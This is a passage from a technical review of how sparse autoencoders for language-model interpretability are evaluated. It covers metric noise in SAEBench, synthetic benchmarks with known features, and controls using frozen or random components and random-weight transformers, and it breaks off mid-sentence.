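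Scoring noise is a less likely explanation, at least for SCR. Chanin repeated that test on an SAE for another small model, GPT-2 small, and the scores varied by only about 2% when he removed 20 latents. A lead of 30% to 40% would be detectable despite that variation. Nobody has ruled out that Matryoshka really suits Pythia less well.

Karvonen and colleagues based their main conclusions on Gemma because it is closer to the models people use. Matryoshka's lead on five of eight metrics is therefore a result about one layer of one model. Scores can differ considerably between layers. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, sparse probing scores were higher in later layers, and unlearning scores were close to zero at every width in the last layer they tested.

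### Noise and training time

Chanin measured the noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. He calls a difference between two SAEs, each scored once, reliable if it exceeds about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those five scores. The factor is this large partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. For one-latent probing, the threshold is 0.004 with the 113 tasks and 0.035 with SAEBench's first list. For TPP with 20 latents removed, the threshold is about 0.06, which is larger than the score itself (0.045), so single runs at that setting cannot reliably rank SAEs with scores this close to zero.

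He also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training, expecting a good metric to rise as they improved. Most metrics rose, but TPP and SCR often fell. TPP fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed, but rose in all of them with ten or fewer removed. With 20 latents removed, SCR fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens in both BatchTopK SAEs and rose very slightly in the Matryoshka SAE that matched one of them in sparsity. Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on SCR therefore grows with training, largely because BatchTopK's score falls.

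Chanin takes these falls as evidence that the metrics are faulty, and recommends abandoning both. The falls alone do not prove this, because absorption can lower the training loss. Longer training could therefore make an SAE worse at separating concepts, and an accurate measure of separation would then fall. This could explain why SCR fell more in BatchTopK SAEs, which have no nesting to discourage absorption. It does not explain as easily why TPP rises or falls depending on how many latents the tester removes. Chanin's stronger evidence against the two metrics comes from synthetic data with known features.

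The metrics gave moderately similar rankings of these four quite different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four similar SAEs, the average was 0.08, close to the zero expected from unrelated rankings. Even sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents gave partly opposite rankings, with a correlation of −0.4. These correlations are imprecise because each comes from only four SAEs.

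The similar SAEs were all Matryoshka SAEs. They differed only in how many shorter lists, from one to four, entered the loss at each training step. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds and scored it at nine points in training. For 34 scores, he then computed how much of the variation came from the choice of variant:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

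V_variant is the variance between the variants' averages, V_seed is the variance between seeds of the same variant, and V_snapshot is the variance between points in the same training run. Pure noise would give a share above 0.20 less than once in 1,000 attempts. Only seven scores passed:

| Score | Share due to the variant |
|---|---|
| Fraction of latents ever active | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 0.40 |
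| Explained variance | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Probing on 113 tasks, one latent | 0.27 |
| Probing on 113 tasks, five latents | 0.25 |
| RAVEL | 0.25 |

Chanin classifies the top four metrics as reconstruction metrics, but one of them, the fraction of active latents, does not measure reconstruction, and the other three measure almost the same thing. The last three metrics need labels. Automated interpretability reached only 0.16, which he counts as weak evidence.

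For one-latent probing on SAEBench's first list, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the random seed for 71%. A different variant scored highest with each of the three seeds, so training each variant only once would have identified a winner mostly by luck.

### Telling noise from dependence on concepts

Noise is the easiest cause of a changed ranking to check, because a noisy ranking will also change when someone repeats the same test or retrains the same designs. On most metrics, the rankings of close Matryoshka variants do change in this way, so they are not evidence about human concepts.

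Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each at two sparsities. For squared error, the spread between the four SAEs was about 14 times the fluctuation between checkpoints. For probing on the 113 tasks, it was 5 to 7 times the fluctuation, so both metrics can detect real differences between such SAEs. For automated interpretability, it was only 1.8 times the fluctuation, so a judge's ratings are much less help in choosing between them.

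A ranking can also change because the procedure differs, even if the human concepts stay the same. SCR and TPP use similar concepts from the same two datasets, but SCR scores are best at a middling L0, while TPP scores are best at an L0 above 400. Since the concepts are so similar, the difference probably comes from the procedure, the noise in TPP, or both. So disagreement between two label-based metrics is not enough to show that the preferred design depends on the concept list.

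To show that the choice of concepts changes which design is preferred, a comparison would have to keep the procedure fixed and change only the concepts. The two versions of one-latent probing nearly do this for width. The Pythia results are indirect evidence for architecture, because the concept list stayed the same but how well the model had learned those concepts probably changed. For L0, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the list.

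Chanin's close variants also hint at a stable disagreement between metrics. The variant with one shorter list had the best squared error in all three seeds, while the variant with two shorter lists did best at probing on the 113 tasks with five latents. Random rankings would produce the same winner in all three seeds once in 16 attempts, so a couple of such cases among 34 scores could be luck.

### The design of Gemma Scope 2

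Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with JumpReLU SAEs trained using a form of the Matryoshka loss. The reasons for choosing JumpReLU and the Matryoshka loss depend on human concepts to different degrees.

McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU because they consider it a "slight Pareto improvement" over other designs, meaning a slightly better trade-off between the goals of an SAE. Researchers usually measure this trade-off by sparsity and reconstruction, which need no labels. JumpReLU also made it easy to penalise very active latents. That penalty needs no labels either, but one reason to use it is that judges find such latents harder to describe.

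*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the collection uses the Matryoshka loss because it has a documented record of reducing absorption. The web page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* also says the loss helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts". SAEBench's evidence on absorption comes from the first-letter test, so results on the 26 letters of the alphabet may well have influenced the design of a major public collection. McDougall and colleagues' main text evaluates reconstruction, how often latents are active, and automated interpretability, but not absorption.

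They write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and they did not settle on a single width or sparsity. For four layers of each model, they released SAEs with four widths, from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, and with L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150, so users of the collection still have to choose among them.

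## Tests in which the right features are known

Nobody can check whether an SAE that scores higher on a metric has found more of a language model's features. Researchers can check this on artificial data, because they build the features themselves. They can also come close in a few tasks simple enough for someone to write down what the model has to know. With artificial data, researchers can compare SAEs without using human concepts, since each built-in feature can be identified by a number. They can also test whether metrics that do use concepts rank SAEs correctly.

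### How SynthSAEBench builds its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to imitate the activations of a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, each a random direction of length 1. An activation is a sum of features plus a constant offset b:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and c_i is its strength, which is usually zero. The program generates each activation in five steps:

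1. Decide at random which features are active. The most common feature has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, with weak correlations between features.
2. Switch off every feature whose parent is inactive. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, which contain 10,880 of the features, and each parent has four children.
3. Keep at most one child of each parent, since an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.
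4. Draw a strength for each active feature, and make a child stronger when its parent is strong.
5. Add up the directions, multiplied by their strengths.

On average, 34 features are active at once. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about this crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

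The benchmark gives every SAE 4,096 latents because its designers expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the model has features. With that many latents, even a perfect SAE would miss three quarters of the benchmark's features. Because the width is fixed, the benchmark can't show which width is best.

It has two main scores for how well an SAE recovers the features. For direction match, a program pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then averages the similarities:

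$$\text{direction match} = \frac{1}{4{,}096} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here w_j is the direction of latent j. Firing match is the average F1 score when each latent is used as a detector for the feature it matches best. A latent that points in exactly the right direction but is active too often has a high direction match and a low firing match.

Neither score involves a human concept, because the features in the data have no names or meanings. The data do contain human assumptions, such as that each feature is a single direction and that many features form trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how much hierarchy or correlation a real model has, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

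### Which SAEs recover the features

They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit designs with L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts what each one explains before choosing the next.

Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best in both direction and firing, but they reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other, with results between those of the other two.

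On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka also led on most metrics that use labelled concepts and lagged on reconstruction. The synthetic result is therefore evidence that builders would have a reason to prefer Matryoshka even without human concepts. But two thirds of the built-in features belong to trees, the kind of data nesting is meant for. Matryoshka's lead mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deepened the trees or varied the features' crowding, correlations and frequency, though ReLU had the best direction match when the features' strengths varied a great deal. All of these variants kept the trees, so they don't show what would happen if most of a model's features had no hierarchy.

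The crowding experiment also shows why reconstruction cannot replace labelled concepts on its own. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its direction match and firing match got worse, because it used accidental overlaps between features to copy the activations more closely. A builder who judged by reconstruction alone would have picked Matching Pursuit, and its apparent advantage would have grown as its latents got worse.

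No SAE recovered the features fully. The best average F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression classifiers trained on labels for the true features. Part of this gap arises because each classifier had a threshold tuned to its feature, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. Still, the classifiers show that the activations contain enough information to detect almost every common feature.

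The best L0 depends on which score the builder uses. With the same data and designs, Chanin found that firing match fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every design except Matryoshka, which peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. Direction match stayed level or rose slightly. Someone who knew every feature could therefore still choose an L0 of 15 or 45 for a BatchTopK SAE, depending on whether the SAE's purpose made it more important to match when features are active or which direction they point in. They would not need a list of concepts to make that choice.

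### Checking the metrics against the true features

Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test SAEBench's metrics. He trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of the five designs and seven L0 values, and ran artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR on them. If a metric is valid, SAEs that recover the known features better should score higher.

Chanin used built-in features in place of professions and languages. Since a human concept may not match a single feature, he simulated some concepts as logical combinations of two or three features. One task, for example, was to detect whether features 17 and 1,098 were both active. His example of "is the letter L" corresponds to a combination in which either of two features is enough.

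He assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. The table labels these "common" and the other 12,288 "rare". Tasks made only from rare features are a control, because an SAE should get no credit for features it has no room to learn. The numbers are rank correlations with direction match.

| Test and simulated concepts | k = 1, or 10 latents removed | k = 4, or 100 removed | k = 16, or 500 removed |
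|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
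| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 35 SAEs, an unrelated metric would have a correlation above about 0.33 or below about -0.33 only once in 20 attempts. Sparse probing therefore passes the test, but its correlations are only moderate at k = 1, the setting that SAEBench emphasises. The value for single features drops at k = 16 because the task becomes too easy. Almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

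Sparse probing mostly agrees less well with firing match. The classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so it does not penalise a latent for firing weakly when its feature is absent. Someone who used sparse probing to choose L0 might therefore choose a value at which many latents do this.

When the tester removes ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP has no correlation with direction match and a correlation of −0.69 with firing match. Firing match mostly falls as L0 rises, so TPP scores may simply rise with L0. This would fit the results on Gemma-2-2B, where TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400. TPP also correlates better with recovery when the tasks use rare features, which is the opposite of what the control should show.

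SCR looks acceptable with ten latents removed, but it failed a more direct check. Chanin built a perfect dictionary, whose latents are the 4,096 most common features with exactly the right strengths. This dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR tended to rank the SAEs in the wrong order.

Removing a fixed number of latents may be the cause. In a perfect dictionary, an unwanted feature has one latent, so a tester who removes ten also removes nine unrelated ones. The same removal does less unnecessary damage in a worse SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents. Removing more latents would put a good dictionary at a greater disadvantage.

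Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the data, and SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. He takes this as further evidence that the metric is unreliable, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. A random ranking of five would reach 0.90 or more once in 24 attempts on average, so the perfect dictionary's low score is much stronger evidence.

These results weaken some of the conclusions from Gemma-2-2B. SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka ranked first, and they supplied much of the evidence that greater width is harmful. Without them, the main evidence against greater width is the absorption score for first letters.

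### What the simulated concepts leave out

Chanin used 92 probing tasks with at most three features each, so the tasks involved at most 276 of the 16,384 features (1.7%). The probing scores still correlated with a measure averaged over all 4,096 latents, so a small random sample of concepts can be enough to compare SAEs.

Chanin could draw a random sample only because he had the complete list of features. His result therefore supports sparse probing as a method, but it doesn't show that professions, languages and product categories are a good sample of a language model's features.

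The simulated concepts also match the features unusually well, because Chanin built every concept from true features. None represents a category that people use but the model lacks. The data also have no separate group of features for which people have no concept. The rare features in the control don't form such a group, because they are missing from the SAE rather than from human language.

Someone could test this case with the same data by marking some of the trees as "named", building all the probing tasks from those trees, and measuring recovery only on the remaining features. The named features should be more common than the others, to imitate real lists of concepts. If the SAEs with the best probing scores were still the ones that recovered the unnamed features best, that would be good evidence that a list of human concepts can stand in for the features missing from it.

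Metrics that need real language are harder to check. Chanin could not test automated interpretability, because an artificial feature has no texts for a judge to describe, or RAVEL, because there is no language model whose answers could change. He also left out absorption, which he regards as a diagnosis of one fault rather than a measure of general quality. So no test with known features supports the judges' ratings, which on Gemma-2-2B favoured wide SAEs and often a low L0.

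### A synthetic test without hierarchy

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler data. They placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and made them active independently of each other, with an average of 20 active at once. They then trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. This gave the SAEs an advantage, because people who train SAEs on language models don't know the right width or sparsity.

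In one version of the data, every feature had the same 0.625% probability of being active. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of the features, which is a single feature. TopK, by contrast, recovered 99.9%.

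Absorption cannot explain this failure, because no feature implied another. The true features were also the sparsest description of the data, so the problem was probably that training did not find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

In the other version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

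The frequencies help to explain how reconstruction can look good when recovery is so poor. Korznikov and colleagues spread the probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2. The most common fraction f of the features then accounts for this share of all activity:

$$\text{share} \approx 1 - 10^{-4.3 f}$$

The share is about 55% for the most common 8% of features and almost 99% for the most common 43%. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active, so an SAE can ignore most of the rare features and still reconstruct almost as well.

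Tests with human concepts could have the same weakness, since the listed concepts are mostly common ones. An SAE that had learned only the most common 8% of a model's features could do well on such a list, and evaluators could not tell from its probing score or its reconstruction that it had missed the rest.

### Why the two studies disagree about Matryoshka

Matryoshka was the best design in SynthSAEBench and one of the worst in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

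| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Features active at once | 34 | 20 |
| Similarity of a feature to its closest neighbour | 0.15 | About 0.36 |
| Features in a hierarchy | Two thirds | None |
| L0 of the SAEs | 15 to 45 | 20 |
| Main measure of recovery | Average similarity of matched pairs | Share of features with a close match |
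| Plain TopK | Not tested | Best |

Without a hierarchy, nesting has nothing to correct and only makes reconstruction harder. The features are also much more crowded than in a real model. The similarity of 0.36 is what 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would produce. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and no plausible number of features would be that crowded if their directions were spread out evenly. More realistic crowding would make the task easier for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated, and they may be right about the effect of the correlations alone.

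The measures of recovery also make the results look further apart than they are. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the usual rule, which counts a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with its best-matching latent exceeds a threshold. Direction match is instead an average of the similarities. With a threshold of 0.8, an SAE whose latents all had a similarity of 0.75 would have a direction match of 0.75 and a recovery rate of zero.

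These differences are not the whole explanation, because Matryoshka came last even when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench's data, which has a hierarchy. With k = 20, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With k = 100, the order was the same, with TopK at 0.83 and Matryoshka at 0.38.

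Matryoshka's score of 0.31 probably reflects poor recovery rather than the way the scores were averaged. If the average covered all 16,384 features, a perfect SAE with 4,096 latents would score only about 0.35, because three quarters of the features would have no latent of their own. But TopK could not have scored 0.83 under those conditions, because with four features for every latent, a latent could at best point midway between its four, with a similarity of about 0.5 to each. The SAEs therefore probably had more than 4,096 latents, or the average covered fewer directions, and 0.31 would be a low score in either case.

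Width and training remain as possible explanations. Korznikov and colleagues say they reused the settings from their own synthetic test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and added a loss term for each group to revive latents that were rarely active. They report that this term improved Matryoshka SAEs, especially at low L0. But the disagreement extends to BatchTopK, whose score of 0.32 is far below 0.56, the lowest direction match among Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's trained SAEs. Some difference in training, width or scoring that is not specific to Matryoshka SAEs must therefore be involved.

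Training both versions of Matryoshka at the same width and scoring them with both measures would probably settle the matter. Until someone does this, tests with known features don't identify a best architecture. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka beat four other designs, but plain TopK was not among them. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success carries over to language models, where it had no clear advantage over controls with partly random weights.

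### Board games

Before SynthSAEBench, researchers looked for real networks in which they could specify the features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one that predicts moves in chess and one that predicts moves in Othello. Although the models receive only lists of moves, the chess model's predicted move is legal 99.8% of the time, and simple classifiers can read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations.

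The researchers wrote down properties of the board that an SAE should find. For chess, they listed each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, which gives 768 properties. For Othello, they listed black and white discs on each square, which gives 128. They also added some strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned, based on their knowledge of the game and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero.

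They measured how well the SAE covers this list G:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\text{latent } i,\, g)$$

For each property, the score is based on the latent that detects it best. A latent counts as active when it exceeds a set fraction of its maximum strength. A second metric, board reconstruction, tests whether the position can be recovered from the latents together. It uses 1,000 games to find which properties are true at least 95% of the time when a given latent is active, then uses those latents to predict the boards in another 1,000 games.

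Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. They introduced p-anneal SAEs, which did about as well as Gated SAEs and better than standard ReLU SAEs, both on the new metrics and on the older ones based on sparsity and reconstruction. Someone choosing between these architectures would have reached much the same conclusion with or without the list of board properties.

They warn that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". A knight's position is a fact about the board, but the model may not have a separate feature for it. Suppose the Othello model recorded whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. An SAE could have a perfect latent for "the disc on d3 is mine". If black and white discs were equally common on d3, that latent's precision and recall for "black disc on d3" would both be 0.5, giving an F1 score of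 0.5. A latent that was active whenever d3 was occupied would score 0.67, although it would not distinguish the colours.

An SAE can also learn valid features that the list leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues inspected latents and found some that represented squares where a player could legally move. The Othello list contains only disc positions, so such a latent would receive no credit, even though the model's only task was to predict legal moves. Many other latents responded to surface properties, such as particular tokens in the list of moves. The researchers call these uninteresting, but the model may well use them.

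### Completing a sentence with a name

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had worked out which parts of the model perform this task, so they had good reasons for their choice of features. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

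They then computed a dictionary from these labels. *SAGE* (2024), a later paper that reuses the method, sets out the calculation. It subtracts the average activation and finds one vector for each value of each attribute, so that the sum of the vectors comes as close as possible to the real activation:

$$x - \bar{x} \approx u_{\text{answer = Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated = John}} + u_{\text{order = answer first}}$$

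Makelov and colleagues tested whether these were the right features. They replaced the model's activations with the sums, and the model still did the task well. They could also make the model treat a different name as the answer by swapping one vector for another. This is stronger evidence than there is for the board-game list, because it shows that the model can do the task with exactly this information.

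They compared SAEs with this dictionary in three ways:

- **Reconstruction:** whether the model can still do the task with the SAE's reconstruction, and whether it fails without it.
- **Control:** how many latents someone has to change to replace one name or the order with another.
- **Interpretation:** whether latents match the attributes, and whether changing them has the effect that this match predicts.

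Some SAE latents matched the attributes, but the SAEs gave less control than the labelled dictionary. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind needed fewer changes than those trained on general web text.

Makelov and colleagues also found two faults in the SAEs trained on the task. When one attribute affected the activation slightly more than another, the SAE tended to learn only the first. It also split attributes with two values, such as the order of the names, into many latents without a clear meaning. Both faults also appeared in toy models with known features, so an SAE can split a feature even when the model contains nothing that corresponds to the pieces. The extra latents are therefore not necessarily valid features that the researchers failed to list.

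They admit that their method may overlook useful SAEs "that do not align with this human-chosen ontology", and they designed the control test to reduce this risk. People still decide which change the model should make, but a program chooses the latents. For each sentence, it searches for latents to remove and others to add, so that the activation becomes similar to the one for a sentence with a different name. The program ignores what the latents mean and can choose different ones for every sentence. An SAE could therefore pass with a latent for "John is repeated and comes first", which combines two of the attributes, or with latents that nobody can interpret.

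The labelled dictionary's vectors are enough for the model to do this task well, so any unlisted features that matter here are probably other ways of dividing up the same information. Nobody has a similar guarantee for the board games, where legal moves are missing from the Othello list, or for ordinary text, where three attributes describe very little of what a language model represents.

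## Controls in which little or nothing was learned

Researchers can compare a trained SAE with a control that has learned little or nothing, even on ordinary language models, where they cannot repeat the tests with known features. If both get nearly the same score, the score is not evidence that the trained SAE found the model's own features.

Researchers can keep the trained language model and leave part of the SAE random, which shows how much of a score depends on what the SAE learned. They can also train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights, which shows how much depends on what the language model learned.

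*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this kind of comparison as a hypothesis test. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon.) The researcher scores B random controls and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the real case}}{B + 1}$$

With one control, p cannot be lower than 1/2. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes 19 controls, all with lower scores than the real case. A low p only shows that random controls rarely do as well, so the size of the gap between the real and control scores matters too.

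### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted kinds of SAE on real language models:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction, while the encoder learns normally.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights fix what each latent responds to, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

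They used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The numbers are averages over three random seeds, except for interpretability, which they ran once.

| Score | No information | Frozen encoder | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Fully trained |
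|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.475 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.852 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.721 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.50 | 0.641 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.720 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.50 | – | – | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For causal editing, "no information" means an edit that changes nothing. It would never change the intended attribute and would always preserve the others, so its average score would be 0.5.

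Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, based on scores of 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. No single control achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, where its gain over changing nothing was about a quarter of the trained SAE's. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on probing.

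The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point r has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is a direction perpendicular to r that training can choose freely. If u is one of the model's features, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature is below 10^−315, but they count only exact matches. A latent that is 0.6 similar to a feature has still learned a good deal about it.

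With a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95, the factor in front of u falls to 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the causal editing score was still 0.681. Fully frozen decoders with the same kind of random start scored 0.562 on causal editing. So a small learned part of each direction seems to be enough for most of the editing score, while directions with no learned part do poorly.

Freezing the decoder is also a weak control for sparse probing and interpretability, because both depend only on when and how strongly latents are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the encoder is a better control for both. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.638 was close to the 0.65 that single coordinates of the raw activation reached in SAEBench, and only about 30% of its latents got an interpretability score above 0.7. Both metrics therefore respond to whether the encoder has learned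 anything, though some latents with random encoder weights still looked meaningful.

On the other two layers, the comparison is weak evidence about causal editing, because a control can easily come close to a trained SAE that has hardly any effect itself. On layer 19, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512, barely more than an edit that changes nothing, and the controls scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.533.

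Statistical tests also show more separation between trained and restricted SAEs than the headline suggests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for one-latent probing, and in 20 for causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, a difference that is not significant could still be real. Explained variance, which separated the SAEs most reliably, is the only one of these metrics that needs no labels or judge. However, an SAE can reconstruct well and still miss most features, as in their synthetic tests.

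Two other results support a milder conclusion. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder gave much less causal control than trained SAEs when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. Makelov and colleagues had already worked out the relevant attributes for this task. Chanin made an SAE from a random projection and gave all its latents the same activation threshold, set to match the L0 of a Gemma Scope SAE. It scored well below the real SAE on all six SAEBench metrics he tried, but it still scored 0.744 and 0.745 on the two versions of sparse probing. He warns that someone could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

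### How a random latent can match a human concept

Korznikov and colleagues explain the high probing scores by the number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands will match a concept by chance. If the model's activations contain information about whether a text is French, some random directions will happen to partly line up with it, and they will do so on new texts too. The scores cannot come from latents that merely happen to fit the training texts, because sparse probing reports accuracy on separate test texts.

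A simplified calculation shows how much the number of latents matters. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. Of 73,728 random directions, the closest to the fixed one will usually have a similarity of about 0.09, which is 4.3 standard deviations above zero.

Suppose the averages for French texts and other texts are ten standard deviations apart along the model's "French" direction, and that the standard deviation within each group is the same in every direction. Along a typical random direction, the averages are about 0.2 standard deviations apart, so a classifier with the best threshold is 54% accurate. Along the best of the 73,728 directions, they are 0.9 standard deviations apart, and the classifier is 67% accurate. The SAE therefore scores well above chance, even though only the language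 model has learned French.

The best score expected by chance rises slowly with an SAE's width. The best of 128 random directions scores about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 4,096 about 3.6. Comparing SAEs of different widths by their best latent for each concept therefore favors the wider one. A builder can correct for this by subtracting the score of a random SAE of the same width.

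### SAEs trained on random language models

In the other kind of control, the SAE learns normally but the language model has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four variants:

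- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and then judged marked examples in a fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random-weight variants overlapped, while the noise variant stayed near chance. The trained and random-weight scores were further apart in the smallest model. Reconstruction scores for the trained and random-weight models were much closer to each other than to those for the noise variant. Heap and colleagues left out loss recovered for the random-weight models because these models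 predict text badly whether or not the SAE replaces their activations.

On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues compared their usual SAEs (64 latents per dimension, k = 32) with tiny ones (2 latents per dimension, k = 4). The tiny SAEs had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered but similar interpretability scores, so the judge's ratings alone would have given little reason to choose one width and sparsity over the other. The ratings did fall sharply in later layers for SAEs trained on only a million tokens, so they can detect some failures.

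The noise variant helps explain why a random model's latents can be easy to describe. In a model with random weights, a token such as "papers" still enters with the same vector every time. The random layers transform this vector, but the outputs for "papers" remain recognisable, and an SAE can give them a latent. A judge sees the same word in every example and easily describes the latent. When fresh noise replaces the embedding, the token no longer has a consistent vector, and the descriptions fail.

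A short piece of algebra shows why random weights need not destroy this structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz plus a little noise, where z is the sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + \text{transformed noise}$$

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse list z the same. In toy experiments with nonlinear layers, Heap and colleagues found that random networks could also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether the sparsity in random language models comes mainly from the text or from the network.

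A random model still carries information about which token it received, and a latent for "papers" describes that information correctly, so the SAE has not necessarily made a mistake. The high rating is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the latent shows what the model learned. The human category here comes from the spelling and vocabulary of the text.

### What did separate trained from random models

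Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate each latent. For the examples that activate a latent most strongly, they computed the entropy

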